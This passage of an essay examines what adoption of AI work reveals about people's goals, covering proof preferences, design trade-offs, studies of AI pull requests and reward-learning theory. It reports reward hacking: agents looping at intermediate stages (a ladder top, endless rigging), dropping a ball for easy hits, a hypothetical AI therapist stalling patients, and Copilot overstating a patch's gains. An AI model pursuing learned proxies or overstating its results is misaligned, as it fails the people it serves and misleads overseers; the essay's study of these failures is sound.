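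The option of doing nothing needs the same care. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" sounds like the place to finish. The robot also treated routes that avoided the lava but never reached the goal as options, so it assumed the person had rejected them and drew badly wrong conclusions. Similarly, a team told to pick a pump may never have considered going without one, in which case its choice isn't evidence that any of the pumps was worth the money.

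### Two correct proofs

Proofs are a simple case because a computer can check their correctness, so the person deciding whether to adopt one doesn't have to judge it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes each step in a formal language and a program checks it. If an AI offers a single proof of a lemma and it passes, almost anyone who needs the lemma for any purpose will accept it, so acceptance can't help distinguish one purpose from another. It shows that the person wanted the lemma, which was already fairly clear from their request.

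If the AI offers two proofs that both pass, the choice between them can't reflect a difference in correctness. The choice still provides at most one bit of information, all of it about other properties.

*Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) surveyed 255 mathematicians (146 doctoral students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty members) to find out what those properties are. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives, such as "elegant" and "clumsy", described it. The study then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups words whose ratings rise and fall together. Psychologists used the same method to arrive at the five broad dimensions of human personality.

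They found four dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group contained negative words such as "careless" and "flimsy", which hardly anyone applied to the proof they had in mind. The dimensions were close to independent. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, although many mathematicians have written that beauty in a proof is more or less simplicity. "Enlightening" correlated with "beautiful" at 0.57.

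If scores on four factors capture much of what mathematicians notice about a proof, an observer has less to learn than a list of 80 adjectives suggests. But the factors accounted for only 45% of the variation in the ratings, and the participants were describing proofs rather than choosing between them. Someone can find one proof beautiful and still adopt an uglier one because it generalises.

People must also differ for a choice to reveal something about the chooser. If every mathematician preferred the same proof, we would learn nothing about any particular mathematician from that preference. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians to rate a short geometrical proof from a well-known anthology of supposedly perfect proofs. The anthology's editors had described this proof as "simply the best". On the aesthetic scale, 60% of the mathematicians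 rated it below the midpoint and 32% above. They also disagreed widely on the other three dimensions, and neither research area nor career stage predicted their ratings.

A choice between two correct proofs can reveal something individual about a mathematician that their job description doesn't, though it is unclear how lasting that is. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians' judgements of a proof's aesthetics tended to move towards the judgements of others. Someone who adopts a proof that a famous colleague praised may therefore reveal more about the colleague's taste than their own.

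People also disagree about what someone who prefers beautiful proofs wants. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota argued that "beautiful" is an evasive way of saying "enlightening". If he was right, people who choose beautiful proofs want to understand the theorem. The correlation of 0.57 fits his view. But Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, found that undergraduates' ratings of a proof's aesthetics were almost unrelated to their scores on two tests of understanding. Those who said they understood a proof better did tend to rate its aesthetics higher, so the feeling of understanding may be enough to make a proof seem beautiful. An analyst would need more evidence than a habit of picking elegant arguments to conclude that a mathematician wants insight.

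In his 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, the philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav describes a thought experiment about people who care only whether a theorem is true. Every mathematician has a desktop oracle called Pythiagora that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. Rav, who compares theorems to headlines, thinks this would be a disaster for mathematics because mathematicians get their methods, concepts and connections between fields from proofs.

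One way to test what adopters want is to offer them the oracle's bare, trustworthy verdict alongside a proof and see whether they read the proof. An engineer who needs to know that a braking program always halts might be content with the verdict. A mathematician who insists on the proof wants more than to know that the theorem is true, whether as a means to something else or for its own sake.

In November 2026, mathematicians came close to running this test on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The newsletter Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day in *Lean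 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so anyone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true had the answer.

Five days after the release, a version appeared that was less than 1/200 as long, at 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that confirmed both versions. Shortening the proof does not make the theorem any more true, so whoever wanted the shorter version had another reason. They most likely wanted a proof that people can hope to read and reuse, though they may just have wanted a file that is quicker to recheck.

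Institutions have also started to ask for more than correctness. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* sets out experimental rules for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The programme committee requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee must therefore value authors' understanding as well as correct and important results.

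The rule may also help overloaded reviewers decide which authors to take seriously. The two previous editions of the conference drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The video requirement is therefore good evidence that the committee wants authors to understand their papers, but weaker evidence that it wants this for its own sake.

### Trade-offs between designs

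No checker can determine which pump is best when one is quieter and another is cheaper, so design choices are informative in a way that accepting a lone correct proof is not. The basic idea comes from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who proposed in his 1966 article *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* that people want goods for their characteristics, and that each good is a bundle of them. Choosing one bundle over another then reveals something about how much weight the chooser puts on each characteristic.

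Suppose the pump system offers these three designs, which are alike in every other way:

| Pump | Noise | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 decibels | $6,000 |
| Standard | 50 decibels | $9,000 |
| Silent | 45 decibels | $12,000 |

Let w be the amount the team would pay to remove one decibel of noise. Standard costs $3,000 more than Basic and is 10 decibels quieter, so a careful team prefers Standard to Basic if w is above $300. Silent costs another $3,000 and removes only 5 more decibels, so the team prefers Standard to Silent if w is below $600. If the team builds Standard, we can infer from that one decision that w is between $300 and $600.

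The bit limit applies here too. Suppose the analyst starts out believing that w is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,200. The team's choice of Standard narrows this range to a quarter of its width, which gives 2 bits. Basic would also have given 2 bits, and Silent only 1, because it would have left half the range. Weighted by the probability of each choice, the average is 1.5 bits, just under the limit of log₂(3), or about 1.58. If the team's choices are noisy, the boundaries between these ranges blur. A team with w at $310 barely prefers Standard to Basic and might pick either.

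All of this assumes that the team could have chosen any option in the table. If Silent took six months to deliver and the boat was due in two, the team could not have bought it. The $600 ceiling then no longer holds, and the team may value silence at $1,000 a decibel. An analyst who saw the table but not the delivery dates would conclude that the team was only moderately interested in quiet.

Characteristics missing from the table cause a similar error. If Standard also comes from the only manufacturer with good customer service, some of what looks like a taste for quiet may be a taste for good service. Market researchers reduce this problem with conjoint analysis, a family of methods that applies Lancaster's idea. They show people descriptions of products, often invented, whose characteristics vary independently, and estimate the weights from the choices or ratings. Nobody varies the characteristics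 this way in an adoption record. A design system that has learned to accept higher prices for quieter pumps will keep offering pumps that are quiet and expensive or loud and cheap, and the record may never include the combinations needed to separate one motive from another.

A team can reveal more by altering a design than by accepting it. Jeon and colleagues point out that when a reward is a weighted sum of characteristics, a single comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. In their example, a demonstration narrows the space more, because the person picks it from everything they could have done. In their simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Engineers who thicken a pump's casing before building it have likewise chosen from many more options than engineers who simply accept the design.

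What a weight reveals about the boat's purpose depends on what other people would have chosen. Suppose an analyst thinks the team is equally likely to want quiet for sleeping or for recording whales. Suppose also that 70% of teams that record whales would choose Silent, but only 20% of teams that just want to sleep would. If the team chooses Silent, the probability that it records whales rises from 50% to 78%, by Bayes' rule. A single purchase therefore gives a useful clue about the plan, but the calculation depends entirely on the two percentages, which come from knowledge of sailors and biologists, not from the table.

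### Patches and their reviewers

Software has by far the largest public record of people accepting and rejecting AI work. Much of the research on it uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. The studies below by Peralta, Ehsani, Alam and Qi and their colleagues all use AIDev, so they cover some of the same decisions. Watanabe and colleagues collected their 567 pull requests separately.

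When a project rejects an AI agent's pull request, there is visible evidence that the code was bad in only about a third of cases. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 717 pull requests from popular projects, using the comments, test results and later commits for each. Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as broken tests, 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

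The merges came with even less explanation. Of 364 merged requests, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no reviewer commits. Reviewers took an active part in 15.4%, half the time by asking the agent for changes and half the time by making changes themselves. They seldom dealt with the core of what the code did, and mostly with missing tests, build settings and the project's own conventions, which are all task criteria.

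Here too, edits reveal more than merges alone. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests had been revised before merging. Of the revisions, 47.7% fixed bugs, 29.0% updated documentation, 27.1% restructured code and 23.4% improved its style, with some counted in more than one category. If somebody tidies a variable name before merging, that is evidence that they care about names.

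#### Rejections that aren't refusals

Many of the workflow causes concern the alternatives to a patch. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 closed bug fixes. The most common reason for closing one, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failing tests came next at 18.1%, and 8.0% addressed problems that had become obsolete or low in priority.

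Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejections of all kinds, of which 562 were still accessible. They found 142 duplicates, or 23% of the sample. A project that closes a duplicate may have wanted the change so much that someone else had already supplied it. Somebody who reads the closure as a choice between this change and no change will conclude that the project didn't want it. This is a more extreme form of the peanut robot's error, because the conclusion is the opposite of the truth.

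Other requests close without anyone judging them. The largest group in the sample, 228 requests or 38%, closed without meaningful human attention, often after long inactivity. Sometimes the agent closes its own request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request in which the coding agent Devin had reworked a calendar program's availability page. No human commented, Devin posted a notice that it was closing the request after seven days of inactivity, and the request closed one second later. It counts as a rejection in the record, though perhaps nobody read the code.

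#### How rarely reviewers mention goals

A single decision about a patch would be most likely to reveal people's deeper aims when a maintainer rejects working code because the project doesn't want what it does. Ehsani and colleagues put 24 of the 600 rejections, or 4%, in a similar category, which they call unwanted features. Even that figure is too high, because their examples include one pull request described as too big to review and another described as superseded by newer changes.

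Watanabe and colleagues found two such cases among 92 rejections. In one, the maintainers decided that a technically correct change missed the performance bottlenecks that mattered. In the other, reviewers cited the project's policy document and decided that a large set of changes wouldn't bring enough benefit. Both closures reveal something about the project's aims, but only because the reviewers wrote down their reasons. Another 59 of the 92 (64.1%) came with no explanation.

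Maintainers may still care about goals despite these low figures. Before an agent opens a pull request, somebody has usually asked it for something, and that request may already have ruled out most of what the project doesn't want. Reviewers would then have little reason to mention goals, even if goals were all they cared about. Rejections without comment could also hide some disagreements about direction. The figures do show that an observer who has only the outcomes and comments will seldom see a goal directly.

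#### Who is asking, and whether it worked

Performance fixes, which aim to make software faster or less wasteful, are easier to examine because someone can run the code and measure the result. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 such fixes written by six AI agents. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

The strongest predictor of a merge was the share of agents' earlier requests that the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Merged and rejected fixes addressed similar kinds of inefficiency and were about as likely to change tests. A merge may therefore reflect a project's general willingness to take code from agents more than its view of the patch, which matters for anyone who trains a system on acceptances.

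The code was still relevant, however. Deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones (26% against 15%), and the difference persisted within the same agent and within the same project. The researchers also showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, each pair from the same project and agent, and asked which it would merge. Without knowing the outcomes, it chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It tended to favour fixes that replaced existing code over fixes that added new mechanisms. Maintainers' choices seem to reflect a taste for lean code, although an observer has to compare fixes within a project to see it.

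A merge also doesn't show that the adopter got what they wanted. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and measured the software before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that nobody had tested. In a separate trial, only 6 of 23 rejected fixes delivered the claimed improvement, but that trial used fewer runs and a different standard, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much better the merged fixes were than the rejected ones.

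The record of a merge can be weak evidence of what the person who merged the code wanted. The owner of an audio library asked OpenAI's Codex to store the results of some calculations so that zooming in on a sound wouldn't repeat them, and merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening the request. The code never filled in a field it needed for a comparison, so it kept repeating the calculations. As with the margarine in Anscombe's example, the owner took something other than what they wanted.

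A written objection can reveal much more than the decision it accompanies. When GitHub's Copilot proposed storing frequently used data in a graphics add-on for a video game, a reviewer asked what this would save "in real world terms". Copilot conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first described. The reviewer then asked the project's owner whether there was any evidence that the code ran often enough to matter, and the request closed within four hours of being opened. The closure alone could have meant a failed test, a duplicate or a lack of time. The questions show that the reviewer wanted a measurable improvement in the running game and wouldn't accept extra code without one, though they don't show why the reviewer works on the add-on.

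## Why choices mix the value of means with the value of ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that learns Alice's likes and dislikes by observing her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but if she eats them for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier kind of ice cream.

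In reinforcement learning terms, the question is how much of the vegetables' value to Alice is reward and how much comes from what they lead to. Suppose that eating vegetables has a reward of −1 for Alice and ice cream has a reward of 2, but she expects the vegetables to bring her another 5 in better health. The vegetables are then worth 4 to her, and she prefers them by a margin of 2. If she simply loved vegetables, with a reward of 4 and no thought for her health, the margin would also be 2. In the logit model with β = 1, she picks the vegetables 88% of the time in both cases, so watching her make this choice for a year wouldn't show which case is true.

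People who adopt AI outputs are nearly always in Alice's position, because the outputs are partial results, such as a pump for a boat or a patch for a software release. It would be strange to judge them only by what they are now. Similarly, someone who has to say which of two unfinished chess games is going better will think about who is likely to win.

### Two developers who behave alike

Potential shaping shows how far behaviour can leave the question open. It uses a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for 90% as much. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Now give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for final states, and change the rewards to

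R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that two developers, Ines and Tom, each get a patch to pass its tests and release it one step later. Ines gets a reward of 0 when the tests pass and 10 at release, so her total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Tom gets 4.5 when the tests pass and 5 at release, so his total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Tom's rewards are Ines's after potential shaping, with a potential of 5 at "tests pass" and 0 everywhere else. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for getting the tests to pass and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 for the release.

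Tom has no more reason than Ines to stop once the tests pass, because the formula also applies to waiting. Each step that Tom leaves the finished patch unreleased gives him 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If he never releases it, these losses add up to 4.5 after discounting, which cancels what he gained and leaves him with 0. Ines also ends up with 0 if she never releases. Any given course of action has the same total for Tom as for Ines, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour in this setting.

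This also means that Ines and Tom are more alike than their rewards suggest. If a release were impossible, getting the tests to pass would be worth nothing overall to either of them. Somebody who values passing tests whether or not a release follows is different. Suppose Uma gets the same 4.5 and 5 as Tom but loses nothing by waiting. Her best choice is still to release at once, so she behaves like the others as long as she makes no mistakes. But waiting a step lowers her total reward by only 0.5, compared with 1 for Ines and Tom. If all three choose according to the logit model with β = 1, Uma's mistakes distinguish her from the others, because she delays 38% of the time at each step and they delay 27% of the time.

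### Which data leave the question open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved how much various kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, even with unlimited data. The main results, leaving aside steps that can never happen, are:

| What the observer has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
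| Perfect behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with logit-style mistakes | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| The exact total reward of every complete history | Potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting point |
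| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Nothing |

We can tell Uma from Ines by their behaviour only if it includes mistakes. Even mistakes don't help us tell Tom from Ines, because if both reported their exact totals for every project they might complete, the totals would match.

The model assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how much is at stake. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfectly consistent ones, which show only the order of the options. They also warn that real people are unlikely to make mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

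The ambiguity is often harmless. If the only aim is to find the best behaviour in the same environment, a learner can use either Ines's rewards or Tom's. But the ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the developers care about. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing it by observing people in several environments.

The last row of the table seems to offer a way to separate the value of means from the value of ends within a single environment. We could show each developer two fragments, one in which the tests go from failing to passing and one in which nothing happens, and ask which is better. The first fragment contains a reward of 0 for Ines and 4.5 for Tom, so Ines should be indifferent and Tom should nearly always choose it.

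But the proof assumes that people judge a fragment only by the reward inside it. Ines will probably prefer to see the tests pass as well, because she can then release the patch. If she answers that way, an observer who relies on the assumption will conclude that she values passing tests for its own sake.

### Three models of what people compare

Researchers have proposed several models of how people judge a fragment, which is a series of states and actions from s₀ to s_T. V\*(s) is the total reward that someone can expect from state s by acting as well as possible, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if they take action a first. Each model gives every fragment a score, and the chance that a person prefers one fragment to another depends on the difference between their scores, as in the logit model.

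| Model | Score of a fragment | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r | The reward during the fragment |
| Regret | −Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)) | How far each action fell short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(s_T) | The reward so far, plus what the person expects from here |

Partial return is the usual assumption in systems that learn from human preferences. Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. (The quantity in the brackets with its sign reversed is the "advantage" of an action, so other papers call this the advantage model.)

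They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the partial return and the coming crash hasn't yet done so, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. Regret is lower for the car that escaped, which most people would presumably prefer. The regret model also ignores luck. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but still made a poor decision.

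To test the models on real people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van makes a delivery across a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. The volunteers then compared pairs of short drives. After excluding those who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every drive.

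The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the answer a person chose, and partial return gave about 54%, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's position more. So they judged what the drives led to as well as what happened in them, even though they knew exactly what each event was worth.

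Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences generated by the regret model identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, and that preferences based on partial return don't always guarantee this. For example, suppose the van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best behaviour would be never to arrive. Yet partial return would give the same preferences between equally long fragments in both cases, because the change adds the same amount to each fragment's total.

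Identifying the best behaviour isn't enough to identify ends, though. Potential shaping changes V\* and Q\* by the same amount in each state, so it leaves regret unchanged. If Ines and Tom judge fragments by regret, their comparisons no longer distinguish Ines from Tom.

Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to express preferences according to the model the learner assumes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This could work with paid annotators. But nobody trains maintainers to merge patches according to partial return, and a maintainer who did so would ignore most of the reasons for merging a patch.

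### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which this assumption misleads a learner. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure on the right as fast as possible, and has to choose between a short move to the left and a longer one to the right. The person chooses the move to the left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that the person knows this too, will conclude that there is something desirable on the left.

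Hausman's point about belief applies here too. The bootstrapped return represents beliefs with a separate term, V(s_T), which is the value the person expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is correct. A learner that fits both r and V to the person's choices can use V to represent their high hopes for the left side of the grid and r to represent the value of the treasure itself.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms:

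- Some reward function captures the person's preferences between possible long-run futures, including uncertain ones.
- The person has some picture of how events would continue from any point, and prefers one partial history to another exactly when they prefer the future that the picture attaches to it. In this picture, where things start makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

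Given these axioms, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between partial histories. In every such pair, r also captures the person's preferences between long-run futures. The theorem holds even if the person's picture of the future is wrong. A mistaken picture affects V, but it changes r only by adding the same constant everywhere, which makes no difference to what the person wants.

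The second axiom is demanding because it rules out choices that people think have permanent effects. For example, a team doesn't satisfy it if they believe the wrong pump could sink their only boat for good. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that rewards depend on states the learner can observe, and that the person has one fixed picture of how the world works, though real people are often unsure.

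To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. That total is about twelve times the number of performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, and a software project has far more than 25 possible states. Learning became significantly slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's expectations about the future by up to eight, because it is harder to see what a person wants now when their choices depend more on what comes later.

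Bootstrapped return is a fairly safe assumption for a learner. If people judge by partial return, the learner can set V to zero everywhere and still get the right answer. But if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, the learner gets the wrong answer whichever of the three models it assumes.

### The comparisons that an adoption record lacks

The theorem relies on preferences between all pairs of partial histories, including pairs that begin in different situations. If choices are noisy, each pair must also come up often enough to show which history the person chooses more than half the time. The logit model is somewhat less demanding, since a learner can work with short histories.

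Adoption records don't contain the comparisons between different starting situations. When the pump team chooses a pump, every option begins from the team's present situation, s₀. Given any r and V that explain the team's choices, we can apply potential shaping to r, leaving out discounting as Marklund and Van Roy do, and subtract the same potential Φ from V. The added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so every option's score changes by the same amount and the team is exactly as likely to choose each option as before. This is true of every decision in the record, so more decisions of the same kind can't settle how much of a pump's worth to the team is reward and how much is value.

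Asking the developers whether they would rather have got the tests to pass or have had them passing all along does separate Ines from Tom. Both histories end with passing tests, so the value of whatever the developers expect afterwards cancels out. Ines has no preference. Tom would rather have got them to pass, because that step is worth 4.5 to him. An interviewer could ask this question, but adoption choices can't reveal the answer, because nobody can choose a different past.

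Marklund and Van Roy found that learning also speeds up when both histories end in the same state, for the same reason. Adoption records seldom include such pairs either, because two different pumps leave the boat in two different states. The nearest equivalent is a choice between two routes to an identical result, such as two coding agents that would write the same patch. That choice can show that the team cares about the route, for example because one agent explains its work, but not what the patch is for.

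Timing also differs. The people in these models see a stretch of events and can judge to some extent whether it is meeting their goals. Marklund and Van Roy stress that their method depends on this ability. Someone who adopts a design usually decides before it has produced any results, so the decision mostly reflects their hopes for it.

### When a learner takes value for reward

Many systems learn rewards by assuming that people choose by partial return, although the evidence suggests that people look ahead. Marklund and colleagues worked out what such a system learns if people instead choose by bootstrapped return between pairs of single steps from the same state. The starting state's own reward cancels out, leaving only the difference in value between the states that the steps lead to. The system has no separate term for that value, so it treats the difference as reward. With unlimited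 data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward it learns is exactly the person's value function plus a constant. With longer fragments, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

Adopting an AI's work is very close to taking a single step from a shared starting point. A system that learned from the pump team in this way would therefore value a quiet pump for everything the team hoped to do with it, but would treat that value as if quiet pumps were good in themselves.

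It is tempting to think that this does no harm. Perhaps a system that rewards itself for useful intermediate steps simply learns faster and does the job the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues refute this with an example that has just three states. It's easiest to follow as a story about the whale researchers:

- In harbour, the reward is 0 per day. Each day that the researchers try to leave, there is a small chance ε that whales are near enough for them to go out.
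- Rigging the microphones is a cold day's work with a reward of −1. Afterwards the researchers can either spend another day rigging or go on to record.
- Recording the whales has a reward of M. The whales then leave, and the boat returns to harbour.

The best plan is to go out whenever possible, rig once and record. Its average reward per day is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 days on average (100 in harbour, one rigging and one recording) and earns 19, or about 0.19 per day.

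Now suppose an AI that runs the boat has learned the right rewards for the harbour and the recording but has wrongly learned a reward of 1 for each day of rigging. Under the learned rewards, a full round earns 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 per day, while rigging every day earns 1 per day. The AI will therefore stay among the whales and rig microphones forever. The true average reward for this is −1 per day, the lowest of any plan.

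The error doesn't have to be that large. With these numbers, the AI stays at the rigging stage if it believes that rigging is worth anything above about 0.2, or 1% of the reward for recording. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the weight β in

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

ignoring changes of scale and constants. They prove that any fixed degree above zero, however small, is enough to cause this failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example with M = 20, a degree of just over 6% is enough.

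The problem is even easier to see at 100%, which is what the standard learner reaches. Measured from the harbour, a day of rigging is worth 18.6 and a day of recording 19.8. Rigging looks nearly as good as recording, and one can do it every day. With ε = 0.01, the standard learner fails in this way whenever M is above about 1.01, which covers practically every case where recording whales is worth the trouble of rigging.

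The harm comes from adding up the learned scores over time. A system that simply picked the next state with the higher score would choose recording, at 19.8, over more rigging, at 18.6. The same mistake may therefore never show in a system that designs one pump per request. It becomes dangerous in an agent that works for a long time and can return repeatedly to the same intermediate stage.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit but other states with high value and low reward are easy to revisit. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for gradually longer. An AI that has learned to treat these short successes as ends could keep producing them and never move the patient past them, especially since a cured patient stops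 coming. A provider who noticed this behaviour would presumably correct it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that another intermediate goal would then take its place.

### The top of the ladder

The three-state example has a real precedent in a video game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents started by imitating an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these comparisons under the partial-return assumption.

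One of the games was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a trained agent that climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. The agent received learned reward for being close to the key, and the top rung, unlike the key, was always available.

It is less clear that human foresight caused this. The worst failures in this game came when Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. These models seem to have come from runs in which the clips were compared by a program that used the true score and didn't look ahead, not by a person. Ibarz and colleagues note that learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and that agents could exploit the imprecise timing. A reward that arrives slightly too early is enough to make the top of a ladder attractive. So the case shows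 what an agent does when its rewards favour a means, but it is weak evidence about why they favour it.

The runs with human annotators are better evidence on that point. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and avoiding death are sensible means in these games, but the agent learned to pursue them as ends.

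Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this sort only when the feedback had stopped. While annotators kept comparing new clips, they could mark down a pointless behaviour as soon as it became common. People who keep using a system can do the same by no longer adopting its output, if they can see that it has stopped making progress. This is harder to see in a research programme that keeps producing plausible lemmas than on a ladder.

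### Why advantage does less harm

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied a similar mistake with a much better outcome. They supposed that people judge by regret while the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then learns the advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other. They proved that using the exact advantage as the reward does not change which behaviour is best.

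The whale researchers show why. In the rigging state, moving on to recording has an advantage of 0, and another day of rigging has an advantage of about −1.19 (the day's reward of −1, minus the 0.19 that an average day earns under the best plan). An agent that adds up advantages loses by each extra day of rigging, so it moves on. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. It adds the value of the state the agent reaches and subtracts the value of the state it was in. Waiting counts against Tom in the same way. A learner that treats value itself as reward adds that value every day and never subtracts anything.

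When options start from the same state and have certain results, and the person's expectations are correct, regret and bootstrapped return differ only by the value of that state. Both models then predict the same choices, so an adoption record can't show which one describes the adopters. A learner that assumes the wrong model may make a harmless or a severe mistake, depending partly on whether it scores states or the actions people take in them, and on what it assumes about situations that nobody compared.

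The reassuring result also depends on the advantages being exact. Comparisons reveal only differences, so the learned advantages may all be slightly too high or slightly too low. If they are too high, an agent may be able to gain a little each time it repeats a loop, in which case it never finishes. If they are too low, the agent loses a little on every loop, so it tries to finish even in a task where it would do better to continue.

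Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that added up the learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest advantage at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the best available loop correctly predicted which method did better. Adding comparisons that included steps after the end of a task, where every reward is 0, brought the learned advantages closer to their correct values, but not all the way.

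They also suggest why training on human preferences had worked so well for ChatGPT and similar systems of the time, even though it relied on partial return. The developers treated each reply as a complete task, so the system had no later steps to add up and only had to find the highest-scoring reply. That reply would be the same whether the score was a reward or an advantage.

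## How changed circumstances separate means from ends

If the pump team always buys for the same boat under the same conditions, its choices won't show whether it wants quiet as a means or for its own sake, but a change in conditions might. Suppose the team starts towing its microphones two kilometres behind the boat, where they can't pick up the pumps. If it wanted quiet pumps only for the recordings, it no longer has a reason to pay extra. If the crew simply likes a quiet boat, the team will keep buying quiet pumps.

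Aristotle's test was to ask whether someone would still choose honour if nothing resulted from it. When circumstances actually change so that an activity no longer brings its usual result, an observer can watch what the person does next.

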